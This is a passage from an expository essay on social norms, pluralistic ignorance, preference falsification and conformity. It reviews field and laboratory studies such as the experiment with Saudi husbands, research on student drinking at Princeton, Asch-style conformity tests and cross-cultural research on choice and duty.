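That doubt is similar to Sen's, because an economist who fits one of these functions will find a rate of exchange between compliance and money even for someone who never considered trading one for the other. This may not matter much for predicting small choices. Krupka and Weber successfully applied weights from one dictator game to another, which suggests that the norm term captures something real about people, at least when little is at stake. But the rate of exchange changed in Bašić and Verrina's games, which is a reason not to use the same weights for a decision about a career or a marriage.

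In several of these models, a person responds to what she *believes* others find appropriate, and she may be mistaken. A diner with v = −1 and w = 2 will usually return her tray if she thinks others in the hall mind when people leave trays behind, even if nobody does.

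## Field studies of people who misjudge what others expect

Diners could keep returning their trays for years in a dining hall where nobody cares about trays. Suppose each diner believes that 80% of the others mind when trays are left behind. Returning her tray is then worth −1 + 2 × 0.8 = 0.6 more to her than leaving it, so she returns it 65% of the time. If she learned that nobody minds, that value would fall to −1 and she would return it 27% of the time.

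Psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for cases where most people privately reject a norm but believe that most others accept it. Daniel Katz, Floyd Allport and Margaret Jenness introduced the idea in 1931. The mistake can last because people keep quiet about views they think are unpopular, and others take their silence for agreement.

Timur Kuran uses the term *preference falsification* for misreporting one's views. He distinguishes the private preference a person holds from the public preference she expresses. As Ross and Wang explain, his theory has three kinds of utility. Intrinsic utility comes from the outcome itself, whatever she says about it. Reputational utility comes from how others react to her stated view, and expressive utility comes from being sincere. Kuran leaves intrinsic utility out of the decision to speak because one person's statement hardly affects the outcome.

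Kuran explained the sudden collapse of communist rule in Eastern Europe and of the Shah's government in Iran by a process in which a few people speaking out leads many others to do the same. For example, a citizen who dislikes her government might gain 2 units of satisfaction from saying so and lose 5 units times the share of people who would condemn her. She speaks out only if she thinks that share is below 40%. A few others, who would gain 4 units, speak out if they think it is below 80%. When she hears them, she lowers her estimate, and once it drops below 40%, she and everyone like her speak out at about the same time.

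People can falsify their preferences without pluralistic ignorance. An employee who laughs at his boss's dull jokes is falsifying his preferences even if he and his colleagues all know what the others think of the jokes. A newcomer who has never mentioned trays, but wrongly assumes that everyone cares about them, has misjudged others without misreporting anything.

### Saudi husbands and women's work

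In 2017, fewer than 15% of Saudi women had a job, and husbands commonly made the final decision on whether their wives worked. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) tested whether husbands were reluctant to let their wives work because they misjudged other men's views.

Researchers recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and brought them together in groups of about 30 from the same area. On average, each man knew 15 of the others in his group. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that "women should be allowed to work outside the home". The men then guessed how many others in the room had agreed, with a prize for the closest guess. The average guess was 63%, and 72% of the men guessed too low.

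The experimenters showed a random half of the men the true figure for their group. Every man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches Saudi women with jobs. Three to five months later, interviewers phoned the men to ask what their wives had done since.

| Outcome | Not told the true figure | Told the true figure |
|---|---|---|
| Signed his wife up | 23.5% | 32.0% |
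| Signed her up, among men who had guessed too low or exactly right | 21.4% | 33.5% |
| Signed her up, among men who had guessed too high | 30.9% | 28.2% |
| Wife had applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife had interviewed for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife worked outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |

The small drop among men who had guessed too high and the rise in employment could both easily be due to chance. The follow-up results also rely on husbands' reports and cover only 381 of the 500 men. Still, the correction seems to have lasted. Men who had seen the true figure guessed that 57% of their neighbours supported women's work, while the others guessed 44%.

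The men might have given the answer they thought a foreign research team wanted. To check, Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 married men across the country. A randomly chosen half read three statements about the labour market and said only how many they agreed with. The other half did the same with those three statements plus the one about women's work. The difference between the two groups' average counts gives the share who support women's work, without any man having to reveal his own view. That share was 80%, almost the same as the 82% who agreed when asked directly.

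In another survey, 59% of men said that their male friends and relatives rarely or very rarely discussed the subject. Men who discussed it very rarely underestimated support by about 40 percentage points, compared with about 4 points for men who discussed it very often. Lack of discussion may cause men to underestimate support, but men who think their friends are conservative may also avoid raising the subject.

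In the last experiment, a survey company offered 291 women a day's work, either phoning people from home or interviewing them in shopping malls for 20% more pay. When recruiters mentioned that 82% of young married men supported women's work, the share choosing the mall rose from 18% to 33%, and the share who turned up to work there rose from 15% to 27%.

### What the husbands wanted

For the men who had not guessed too high, applying the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 would imply that they disliked signing up by 1.30 without the information about other men and by 0.69 with it. The information nearly halved their apparent dislike.

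Even Hausman, who includes norms in preferences, would not infer the husbands' preferences directly from their earlier refusals. The refusals resemble Tony's choice to go to another pizzeria because he believed that his favourite was closed. A husband who expected his neighbours to disapprove thought he was choosing between a gift card and a job search that would embarrass him. In fact most of his neighbours would have approved, so his refusal is weak evidence of how he ranked the options he actually had. Bicchieri could add that his conditional preference may have stayed the same, and that he was only wrong about which condition held.

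The experiment provides much less evidence about what the men want once their beliefs are accurate. A man who learns that 87% of his group support women's work may sign his wife up because he always wanted to, or because it now looks respectable. Even with his mistake corrected, he may still be conforming to what he thinks others approve of. If his neighbours really had disapproved, accurate information would not have changed his choice, and an observer still wouldn't know what he privately wanted.

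Most of the informed men (68%) still took the gift card. That needn't contradict their stated opinions, because a man can think women should be allowed to work without wanting his own wife to look for a job. About two thirds of the men said their wives already worked, most of them from home. The husbands made the choice, and the experimenters didn't ask the wives, who may have preferred something different.

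### Whether a correction also changes minds

The men may have changed their own opinions when they heard what others thought, and Bursztyn and colleagues didn't ask for their opinions again afterwards. But the effect was just as large among men who had supported women's work from the start, which suggests that most of it didn't come from persuasion. Among the 65 men who had been opposed, sign-ups also rose by about 11 percentage points, but that group is too small to rule out chance. Those men might have changed their minds or just stopped worrying about their reputations.

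In *Norms Behind Closed Doors*, Boltz, Bustelo and colleagues (2026) describe a newer experiment in Bogotá, which tested the effect of giving people personalised information about local attitudes to working mothers. The sample was 1,732 couples with young children. Nearly all of them supported working mothers, but both men and women, especially men, underestimated how much others did. The information corrected these beliefs without changing anyone's own attitude. Men who received it were nine percentage points more likely to put their wife first for a scarce career opportunity.

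This is the best evidence here that a mistaken belief about others can by itself hold back a choice. It also shows that the effect can be limited, since women's own choices changed little and the effects were concentrated among women already active in the labour market.

Other corrections do seem to change minds. *Should Mothers Work?*, a study in the United States, found that people changed their own views on whether mothers should work after learning what their peers recommended. They also donated more to an organisation that supports women in the workplace. The students in Milan similarly changed their view of the right gift after seeing others' opinions. So when people choose differently after a correction, we can't assume they are acting on a preference they had been hiding. To find out, an experimenter has to measure people's own views before and after the correction, as Boltz and colleagues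 did.

The information participants receive can also cover more than a norm. *Information and Social Norms* describes an experiment in which female students at a Saudi university learned about both the labour market and their classmates' plans. The students had underestimated how many of their classmates expected to work, and the information made them more likely to expect to work themselves, but they could have been responding to what they learned about the labour market. When the experimenters also drew students' attention to their parents, the effect didn't shrink, though more of the students expected to work in education, a more socially acceptable field for women.

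### Drinking at Princeton

Research on student drinking raises a different possibility, that people come to hold a view they wrongly attributed to others. In 1993 the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller reported that Princeton students felt less comfortable with drinking on campus than they thought the average student did. Any one student could be right, but students can't on average be less comfortable than the average student. The students also overestimated how much other students agreed with one another.

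Schroeder and Prentice (1998), in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, asked new students the same questions. On a scale from 1 to 11, the students rated their own comfort at 6.98 on average and the average student's at 7.76. Both numbers are above the midpoint of 6, so the students were, on average, fairly comfortable with the drinking norm and thought others were more so. To say that most of them privately rejected it would be an exaggeration.

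About half of the eligible first-year students, 452 in all, attended discussions about alcohol. Some groups learned about the misperception and talked about how it might arise, while others discussed how to make responsible decisions. Four to six months later, students who had learned about the misperception reported 3.10 drinks a week, compared with 5.05 for those who had discussed responsible decisions.

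The result is encouraging but may not hold up. Only 143 of the students completed the follow-up, they reported their own drinking, and the difference was barely significant (p = 0.05). The study also lacked a comparison group that had no discussion.

The explanation is also less simple than in Riyadh. By the follow-up, the gap between students' own comfort and the comfort they attributed to others had shrunk from 0.78 to 0.25, but it shrank equally in both kinds of group. Learning about the misperception therefore doesn't seem to have reduced drinking by changing students' estimate of the average. Schroeder and Prentice suggest that it weakened the pressure to conform, because a norm loses force when people know that not everyone supports it.

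Prentice and Miller's earlier research also found that male students' private attitudes moved over time towards the position they had mistakenly attributed to the average student. Kuran likewise thought that people who keep expressing a false preference sometimes come to hold it. If enough students change, the false belief about the average student becomes true. A researcher who arrived a few years later would find students who liked the drinking norm and correctly believed that others did too, and would see no sign of the earlier mistake.

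### A trap without a mistake

People can also dislike a shared practice while being entirely right about what others do. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, studied this possibility with TikTok and Instagram. More than 1,000 American college students said how much money they would need, or would pay, to go without an app for four weeks. The experimenters might later make them a random offer and hold them to their answers, so students had a reason to be honest. These are the average answers of current users:

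| Who stops for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| The student, when others on campus have also had an offer to stop | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| The student and all other participants on campus | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The last row suggests that the average user would be better off if neither she nor her classmates used the two apps, although the first row alone would imply that students value both highly.

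Both can be true because a student's alternative changes. Let u(1, X) be her utility from using TikTok when a share X of the others use it, u(0, X) her utility from staying off it while they use it, and u(0, 0) her utility if nobody does, which we can set at zero. The answers then give, in dollars:

u(1, X) − u(0, X) = 55

u(1, X) − u(0, 0) = −24

Using TikTok is worth −24 to her, and being the only person without it is worth −79, so she uses it, although she would prefer 0. These figures are only approximate, because people outside the campus would still be on the app.

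Bursztyn and colleagues point out that people can be caught in such a trap without holding false beliefs or lacking self-control. Telling these students the truth about their classmates wouldn't free them, because their classmates really are on TikTok. Like the woman who wears a veil only because others expect it, they would prefer a different situation, and the experiment measures how strongly they prefer it.

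However, the pressure may not come from a social norm in the strict sense. *Product market traps in social media*, a 2026 policy brief by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, reports that 76% of Instagram users and 40% of TikTok users who wanted the app gone from their network gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. A student can fear missing news and invitations without thinking that anyone would disapprove if she left.

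Some students may simply have disliked technology companies or other people's phone habits. To check this, the economists repeated the experiment with map apps. People valued these apps even when everyone would lose them, and only 5% said they would prefer a world without them.

The share of users who feel trapped is harder to estimate. Only about half of the students who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and those who did may differ from other users. The share also depends on the question. Among TikTok users, 60% would pay for a four-week shutdown on their campus, but 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without the app. Among Instagram users, 46% would pay for a shutdown and 57% would prefer a world without the app. The answers needn't match, because a month's break shared with classmates differs from abolishing an app, but neither percentage alone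 is a reliable measure of how many people use an app they wish didn't exist.

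## Psychological studies of whether conformity changes private judgement

A student who joins TikTok only because her classmates use it may come to like it. Similarly, some Princeton men grew more comfortable with drinking after overestimating how comfortable other students were with it. Psychologists have tried since the 1950s to distinguish such changes of mind from outward conformity.

### Compliance, identification and internalisation

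In an early experiment, the psychologist Herbert Kelman had seventh-grade pupils listen to an argument about comic books that went against their own opinions, then write essays giving their views. He strongly encouraged some of them to support the speaker and promised them an attractive reward, but left others much freer. Kelman (2006) recalled in *Interests, Relationships, Identities* that the pupils under pressure conformed more in their essays, but questionnaires showed that the freer pupils had changed their own opinions more.

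Kelman first took this as evidence for two processes, public conformity and private acceptance. But religious converts and victims of brainwashing seemed to fit neither. Their beliefs really change, yet remain dependent on support from other people. He therefore distinguished three processes:

| Process | Why a person accepts the influence | When the new behaviour appears |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | To gain reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval | When the people who influenced her may find out |
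| Identification | To keep up a relationship or role that is part of how she sees herself | When that relationship or role is on her mind |
| Internalisation | Because the behaviour fits her own values | When those values bear on the matter |

A diner who only complies with a tray-return rule leaves her tray on the table when the food hall is empty. One who thinks of herself as a loyal regular (identification) may return it even then, and so may one who wants to spare the cleaners work (internalisation). Returning a tray in an empty hall therefore rules out compliance at most. Many social scientists call a rule internalised once people follow it unobserved, but Kelman's term is narrower, because people may also do so through identification.

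In an experiment published in 1958, Kelman tested the distinction on Black first-year college students, who heard a taped interview about the Supreme Court's decision on school segregation. In different versions, the speaker came across as powerful, attractive, credible or none of these. Students who heard the powerful speaker showed changed attitudes only on a questionnaire that he would supposedly see. Those who heard the attractive speaker showed the change when they had him in mind, even if he would not see their answers. Those who heard the credible speaker showed it even when he would not see their answers and they did not have him in mind. The results closely match the theory, but they concern the effect of one recording on one opinion, whereas people usually learn norms over years.

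Kelman also linked the processes to what people feel when they break a standard. He expected them to feel fear or embarrassment when they break a rule they merely comply with, guilt or shame when they fail to meet the expectations of a role, and regret or disappointment in themselves when they violate their own values. Research on women undergoing abortion largely confirmed several of these hypotheses. If he is right, a diner's guilt about leaving her tray behind is a sign of identification, and we can't infer from it that she values clearing up.

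### The reasons people give

Guilt also has a separate place in self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed. They arrange people's reasons for doing things they don't do for fun on a scale from outside control to self-direction:

- *External regulation*: she acts for a reward or to avoid a punishment.
- *Introjected regulation*: she acts to avoid guilt or shame, or to feel worthy.
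- *Identified regulation*: she considers the act important.
- *Integrated regulation*: she also finds that it fits with her other values and her idea of who she is.

Confusingly, "identified" regulation is closer to Kelman's internalisation than to his identification.

Researchers usually measure these motives by asking people how much they agree with different reasons for doing something. Ryan and James Connell, for instance, asked schoolchildren whether they did their homework because they would get into trouble otherwise (external), because they would feel bad about themselves if they didn't (introjected), or because they wanted to understand the subject (identified). Children with more introjected reasons tried harder but were more anxious and coped worse with failure. Those with more identified reasons also tried harder, and they enjoyed school more and coped better with failure.

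The difference may also affect how long people keep going. When Luc Pelletier and colleagues followed competitive swimmers, identified reasons predicted who was still swimming after both 10 and 22 months, but introjected reasons predicted this only at 10 months. Researchers who followed the swimmers for less than a year could easily have mistaken those motivated by guilt for those motivated by conviction.

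These are correlations, so children who do well at school may find it easier to call homework important. The answers are also self-reports, with the same weakness as the Singapore diners' claims to act from social responsibility. Never being allowed to question a duty can also lead a person to say sincerely that it matters to her. Her reason would count as identified on the questionnaire but fail some philosophical tests of whether a value is one's own.

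### Asch's lines

Solomon Asch's experiments from the 1950s avoid self-reports by giving people a question with an obvious answer. Each participant compared the lengths of lines after several confederates, who secretly worked for Asch, all gave the same wrong answer. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 210 people and five confederates per group. Participants gave the wrong answer 33% of the time, about as often as in Asch's original. This fell to 25% when correct answers earned money. On political statements, participants conformed 38% of the time.

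*The effects of social feedback on private opinions* (Sarközi, Jütersonke and colleagues, 2022) reports that most of Asch's participants who gave in admitted to adopting the group's answer deliberately. Some thought their own eyes were at fault, and others were afraid of being judged. Very few said they hadn't noticed the group's influence.

When Asch let participants write their answers privately after hearing the majority, the error rate fell to 12.5%, according to *Asch*, a set of study notes on Knowt. That would suggest that most of the conformity did not reflect a change in private judgement. But Rod Bond and Peter Smith's 1996 review of nearly 100 studies found no difference between public and anonymous answers, according to *Social Influence Modulates the Neural Computation of Value* (Zaki, Schirmer and Mitchell, 2011).

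Newer experiments that vary privacy directly do find a difference. In *Increased Conformity to Social Hierarchy Under Public Eyes*, people rated abstract images, learned a partner's ratings and then rated the images again. They moved towards a higher-ranking partner's ratings more in public than in private. Kim, Kim and Kim (2023) found the same in *Distinctive Roles of Medial Prefrontal Cortex Subregions in Strategic Conformity to Social Hierarchy*. An audience evidently increases conformity in some settings, at least towards people of higher status.

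Private agreement isn't proof of acceptance either. Zaki and colleagues doubt that people who privately write down an obviously wrong answer believe it, since they may still be conforming to an imagined audience. And if a participant does come to believe the group, he has accepted a claim about the length of a line. He might trust several people's eyesight over his own without caring what the group wants.

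### Rating the same face twice

Matters of taste come closer to values than matters of fact do. In *Reinforcement Learning Signal Predicts Social Conformity*, Klucharev, Hytönen and colleagues (2009) scanned people's brains while they rated the attractiveness of faces and learned how a group had supposedly rated the same faces. People later moved their ratings towards the group's. When they disagreed with the group, the scans showed a response like the one that occurs when a reward is smaller than expected, and a stronger response predicted a larger change in their ratings.

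Zaki and colleagues had fourteen men rate 180 women's faces from 1 to 7. After most ratings, the men saw an invented average, supposedly from several hundred other men, that either matched their own rating or differed by two or three points. Half an hour later, they rated the faces again in a scanner, without seeing the averages. Among faces the men had first rated about equally, ratings rose by 0.10 when the invented average had been higher than their own rating and fell by 0.33 when it had been lower.

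Two brain regions that respond to rewards, the nucleus accumbens and the orbitofrontal cortex, were also more active for the faces that others had supposedly rated higher. Winning $2 prizes in a game activated the same regions in these men. Zaki and colleagues saw no clear way for mere pressure to agree to alter a brain response to value, so they concluded that the men had privately accepted the group's view.

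That inference seems premature. Agreeing with other people may be rewarding, as Klucharev's results suggest, so a man could respond to a supposedly popular face because he expects approval for rating it highly. The brain evidence is also mixed. In an earlier study by Gregory Berns and colleagues, which Zaki and colleagues discuss, teenagers moved their ratings of songs towards popular opinion without any such change in the two reward regions. Activity rose in regions that Berns and colleagues linked to anxiety about rejection. But the teenagers rated each song again within seconds, when the pressure to agree was probably greater.

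In *MEG signatures of long-term effects of agreement and disagreement with the majority*, Gorin, Klucharev and colleagues (2021) used magnetoencephalography (MEG) to record brain activity while people judged how trustworthy faces looked. Participants rated the faces again half an hour after learning the group's ratings. They moved towards the group's rating in 46% of cases, moved away from it in 26%, and repeated their first rating in the rest. The orbitofrontal cortex responded more strongly to faces on which they had disagreed with the group, but the response didn't differ significantly between faces that the group had rated higher and lower. The response could therefore reflect the earlier disagreement rather than a new opinion of the face.

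People may also copy others without finding agreement rewarding. In *Reward and Imitation in Social Conformity*, Mauter and Liljeholm (2026) had 359 people gamble online in groups of three. Each player chose between two shapes and then saw the others' choices and what both shapes paid. After a loss, players were more likely to choose the same shape again if both of the others had chosen it too. The shapes also changed colour according to the result. Players came to like colours that appeared when they won money, but not colours that appeared when everyone agreed. A model in which players imitate one another fitted their choices better than one in which agreement is a reward.

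### A statistical illusion

A simpler problem, regression to the mean, affects many of the rating studies. Suppose a student normally thinks a face deserves 5 out of 8 but happens to give it 7. The invented group rating can be three points lower but only one point higher, so it is more likely to be lower. When she rates the face again, she will probably give it a rating nearer 5 even without the group's influence, and she will seem to have followed the group.

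Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology studies*, showed that regression to the mean can look like conformity. A computer generated group ratings of faces but hid them from the 13 students in the study. With the method that Klucharev and colleagues had used, the students still appeared to conform strongly to those ratings. The effect disappeared when Yu and Chen compared faces with similar first ratings, as Zaki and colleagues had done.

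Some of the conformity is real, though. In *Assessing and correcting for regression toward the mean in deviance-induced social conformity*, Schnuerch, Schnuerch and Gibbons (2015) had 54 women rate faces twice and showed only half of them the group's ratings. Both halves seemed to move towards the group, but the women who had seen its ratings moved significantly more.

### How long the change lasts

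Huang, Kendrick and Yu (2014), in *Conformity to the opinions of other people lasts for no more than 3 days*, tested how long such changes last. Chinese college students rated 280 faces and saw how 200 other students had supposedly rated each one. They rated the faces again after one day, three days, a week or three months. The group's influence was still there after one and three days, but Huang and colleagues found no sign of it after a week or three months, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Personal Judgments Are Swayed by Group Opinion, but Only for 3 Days*. The researchers controlled for regression to the mean.

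Huang and colleagues think the students' private opinions did change, though briefly. The students may also have forgotten the group's ratings, since they saw each one only once among 280. Social norms are different because people encounter them repeatedly. The experiment is good evidence that one exposure to other people's opinions has a short-lived effect, but weak evidence about the effect of a rule someone has heard since childhood.

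Sarközi and colleagues studied a moral question, asking people in Leipzig how much they agreed that killing and eating animals is part of human nature. In a laboratory, some participants gave their opinion again and received two comments on it, supposedly from other participants. Up to two weeks later, everyone answered once more, anonymously and online. On a scale from 0 to 100, average agreement fell from 45.0 to 40.3 among the 172 who had received comments and rose from 45.8 to 46.1 among the 57 who hadn't.

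The fall among those who had received comments was statistically significant, but the difference between the two groups' changes could easily be due to chance. The results also contradicted the theory that Sarközi and colleagues were testing. They expected one supportive and one critical comment to cancel out, yet people who received that mixture changed the most. The study therefore offers little evidence that a few strangers' comments have a lasting effect on moral opinions.

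### Rules that children enforce

Young children learn norms much more readily than these adults changed their opinions. Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello showed two- and three-year-olds an invented game, then had a puppet play it differently. The three-year-olds in particular objected, often by telling the puppet it was playing the game wrong, though they gained nothing obvious by correcting it. In later work by Marco Schmidt and colleagues, three-year-olds objected even when they had seen an adult do something only once, with no hint that it was a rule.

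Children seem to start following their peers' tastes later than they start learning how games are played. In *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children*, six-year-olds moved their ratings of faces towards those of other children and still showed the effect a day later, while younger children didn't conform. Learning how to play a game may therefore be a different process from coming to share someone's opinion.

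The philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed a theory of the intrinsic motivation that Kelly and Davis relied on in criticizing Bicchieri. In their theory, one set of psychological mechanisms picks up the rules of the surrounding community. Another stores them and motivates people to follow them and to punish those who don't, even when they expect no reward.

The children's protests fit this theory well, but there are other explanations. A child may want to please the adult who demonstrated the game, or may correct the puppet as she would if it called a dog a cat. Her protest is good evidence that she thinks there is a right way to play, but weaker evidence that she would play that way herself if she were alone and another way were more fun.

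People can also be intrinsically motivated to follow a norm that they reject. A man who left a religion that forbids pork twenty years ago might see nothing wrong with eating pork and cook it for his friends, but feel guilty when he tries it and so avoid it even when he is alone. On Sripada and Stich's theory, he may still have the rule stored. In self-determination theory, his reason for abstaining is introjected, because he does it to avoid guilt. A psychologist who tested him privately every year would be right to conclude that he had taken in the norm, but would have to ask him whether he agreed with it.

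## Comparisons between cultures

A man who avoids pork out of guilt gets little pleasure from keeping the rule. Other people are glad to do what their family or neighbours expect, and psychologists have asked whether this is more common in some societies than in others. If so, how well a dutiful act reflects a person's values could depend on the society they live in.

Studies that compare countries find differences, but it is hard to say what causes them. People in some countries may choose mostly by what they like, while people in others also consider what is practical or what their relatives want, so "preference" covers more there. Countries may also differ in how far people have internalised their duties. Or people may feel much the same everywhere but answer questionnaires differently, perhaps because good manners in one country require saying that one enjoys helping.

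### Liking a pen and choosing it

In *Let Your Preference Be Your Guide?*, Savani, Markus and Conner (2008) compared middle-class students in Mumbai and northern California. By "preference" they meant liking, which is much narrower than Hausman's total ranking. In one study, 49 Americans and 60 Indians answered six questions about each of five black gel pens, such as how much they liked the design, and then took one home. 84% of the Americans took the pen they had rated highest, compared with 62% of the Indians. In another study, 30 students from each country rated pictures of consumer goods and then made hypothetical choices from sets of four. The Americans chose their highest-rated item 73% of the time and the Indians 63%.

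The Indian students had clear likes and dislikes. When 178 Indian and American students rated 72 items twice, the Indians were about as fast as the Americans and nearly as consistent, giving the same rating both times for 60% of the items, compared with 63% for the Americans. The Indians also distinguished more sharply between the pens. Some might have been too modest to take the most valuable pen, so Savani and colleagues asked another 102 Indian students to guess what each one cost. The guesses didn't help predict which pen they took.

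Something other than liking therefore seems to have guided more of the Indians' choices than the Americans'. Savani and colleagues cite research in which a product's practicality predicted Indians' choices better than Americans'. They also cite a survey in which about half of the Indians, compared with 5% of the Americans, said they would marry someone who met all their requirements but whom they didn't love. In Hausman's terms, those Indians may still prefer the marriage, if they care about their families' wishes and a stable household as well as love.

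It is less clear whether other people's expectations drew the students away from their favourites. In five further experiments, Savani and Markus made the situation more social, for instance by having a friend watch the participant choose, but this did not change how often Indians chose what they liked. However, friends probably have no opinion about which gel pen someone should own, so their presence may not have brought any norm to mind.

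Savani, Wadhwa and colleagues (2015), in *When norms loom larger than the self*, varied the norm more directly. After participants rated products, the researchers made social norms more or less prominent and then had them choose. When norms were prominent, Indians followed their own ratings less often, while Americans' choices didn't change. Yet both groups believed that most people would disapprove of someone who chose mainly by their own preferences. In the utility function with private taste v and norm weight w, the expectation e was similar in both countries, but w was larger for Indians.

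Different ways of answering questionnaires can't easily explain this result, because the participants gave their ratings before the researchers brought up the norm. The experiment is less informative about internalisation, because a reminder of the norm may have made Indian participants think about what others would say, or about what they themselves considered right.

### When somebody else chooses

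Savani, Markus and Conner also tested how much people mind losing a choice. They let 68 Americans and 97 Indians pick a pen, then told some of them that it was the last of its kind and replaced it with a different one. Americans liked these replacements less than other Americans liked the pens they had picked, while Indians liked both equally. Because of a clerical error, the Americans had used a seven-point scale and the Indians a four-point one, which could have created a false difference between the countries. But in another study, the experimenter picked the pen for some of 106 students, who all used a five-point scale, and the result was the same.

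In *Rethinking the Value of Choice*, Iyengar and Lepper (1999) found that some children do better when others choose for them. In one experiment, Asian American and Anglo-American children aged seven to nine did a learning activity that they, their mothers or an experimenter had chosen. The Anglo-American children were most motivated when they had chosen for themselves. The Asian American children were most motivated when someone they trusted had chosen, whether an authority figure or, in a second study, their peers.

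The researchers judged motivation partly by how long the children kept at the task once they were free to do something else, so the results don't just reflect polite answers. But they don't show that the Asian American children had internalised anything in Kelman's sense. A girl who works hard on a puzzle because her mother chose it may lose interest if she learns that a stranger chose it. That would be identification, since her effort depends on the relationship. She might also think that her mother knows which puzzles suit her.

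In *What Drives Whom?*, Hernandez and Iyengar propose that people from cultures that stress interdependence act more as members of a group than as separate individuals. On this account, "we chose it" can motivate the girl the way "I chose it" motivates somebody else. This resembles Schmid's argument that people can act on shared goals, and it makes her motives harder to divide into her own wishes and her mother's expectations.

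### Whether duty is satisfying

Joan Miller has studied duty in India and the United States for decades. Savani, Markus and Conner describe her research with David Bersoff, in which Americans felt more responsible for helping people they liked, while Indians felt obliged to help whether or not they liked the person. *A Cultural Psychology of Agency*, an overview of this line of research, reports that Americans associate more satisfaction with acting autonomously than with meeting social expectations, but Indians associate high satisfaction with both.

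In a 2011 study by Miller, Das and Chakravarthy, Americans associated less satisfaction and less sense of choice with helping friends and relatives when others strongly expected it. Strong expectations made little difference for Indians. In 2018, Emma Buchtel and colleagues reported a similar contrast in daily life. People of Chinese heritage felt more overlap between what they had to do and what they wanted to do than people of Western European heritage did, and they had more positive feelings about their obligations.

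*I Felt a Strong Obligation to Help* (Romens, Tuan and colleagues, 2019) compared how Indians and Euro Americans experienced supporting others. Indians were more aware of feeling obliged, but only Euro Americans associated obligation with negative feelings. The study was a conference poster and deserves little weight on its own, but its results agree with those of the other studies.

We would expect these findings if Indians had internalised family duties more fully than Americans, but they are also the findings most open to the objection about questionnaires. An Indian participant may know that a good son is supposed to be happy to help, and an American may know that a self-respecting adult is supposed to do things because he wants to. Both could feel the same mixture of affection and annoyance, yet give the answers their own societies approve of.

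Physical measurements would help here because people can't adjust their blood pressure to appear dutiful. Earlier research linked obligations to poorer health, including effects on blood pressure and heart rate. But as Hartanto (2020) points out, most of it used Western samples, so it can't show whether duty is less of a strain elsewhere.

Another way to avoid this problem is to measure how much work people do. Tripathi (2018) invited people in the United States and India to evaluate posters in a voluntary online task, and recorded how much they did and how long they spent on it. Instructions that emphasised personal choice led Americans to do more work and Indians to do less. That difference is hard to attribute to the way people fill in forms. However, the task measured how emphasising choice affects effort, and people can work hard at a duty they dislike.

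### Autonomy without independence

Deci and Ryan's self-determination theory holds that everybody needs autonomy. The results from India and from the Asian American children seem to contradict this. The theory's defenders answer that critics have confused autonomy with independence. Chirkov and Ryan (2001) define autonomy as acting willingly and independence as not relying on others. A son who gladly follows his father's advice about a career is autonomous but not independent. A student who pays her own rent only because her parents insist is more independent than he is, but less autonomous. Beyers, Soenens and Vansteenkiste's *Autonomy in adolescence* (2024) draws the same distinction in research on teenagers, which at first treated autonomy as separation from parents.

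In *Differentiating Autonomy From Individualism and Independence* (2003), Valery Chirkov and colleagues asked 559 people from South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States why they followed various cultural practices, some individualist and some collectivist. People who followed them for more autonomous reasons reported greater well-being in all four countries, among both men and women. This supports the view that following a norm willingly is good for people in many places, and that people can embrace a collectivist norm as fully as an individualist one.

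The evidence is weaker than its international scope suggests, because both the reasons and the well-being were self-reported. Someone who tends to describe her life positively will say both that she values her traditions and that she is happy, which would produce a correlation in every country. The theory is also hard to refute if researchers count anyone who is content to follow a norm as autonomous. Tripathi's experiment is a more demanding test, and its results don't fit the theory easily. A defender could reply that the instructions stressed individual choice, which is closer to independence than to autonomy.

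Chirkov and colleagues also found that people had internalised "horizontal" practices, in which people treat each other as equals, more than "vertical" ones, which involve rank. For example, a Korean office worker may share food with colleagues because he thinks it right, but bow to his manager because he has to. So how far people internalise a norm depends partly on what it requires, as well as on where they live.

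### How strict norms are

Countries also differ in how strictly people enforce norms. In 2011, Michele Gelfand and colleagues published a survey of 6,823 people in 33 countries. Respondents said, for example, whether their country had many norms that people were supposed to follow, and how appropriate it was to sing or argue in a library, on a bus or at a party. Gelfand calls countries with strong norms and little tolerance for breaking them "tight", and the others "loose". India, Pakistan, Malaysia, Singapore and South Korea were among the tightest, Ukraine was the loosest, and the United States was on the looser side.

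A country's score for strictness measures the pressure to follow norms, but not how many people would have followed them without that pressure. People in tight countries have more to fear from breaking a norm. If that fear is the main reason they conform, an observer should discount their conformity more heavily as evidence of what they prefer. But strict enforcement may also teach people to accept a norm, and people may enforce a norm strictly because they already believe in it. In both cases the observer should discount conformity less.

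National scores are also a poor guide to particular norms. Singapore is one of the tightest countries in the survey, yet for years many of its diners ignored the government's appeals to return their trays.

### Differences within countries

None of these studies describes whole nations. Savani, Markus and Conner warned against generalising beyond educated, urban, middle-class young people, and beyond everyday purchases. Their American students also came from California, which Gelfand later ranked as the loosest American state.

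Social class also affects how people respond to choice. Middle-class Americans like a pen more if they chose it themselves, but in an earlier study that Savani, Markus and Conner cite, working-class Americans of European descent didn't. In this they resembled the students in Mumbai. *Social Class Differences in Consumer Choices* (2016) found that working-class Americans were more sensitive to other people's choices than middle-class Americans. Stephens, Fryberg and Markus (2011), in *When choice does not equal freedom*, found that working-class participants associated choice less with freedom and more with difficulty. They also preferred a shirt that a woman had accepted from another person to one she had chosen herself. Markus and Schwartz conclude that the university-educated people in most research on choice don't represent everyone else well.

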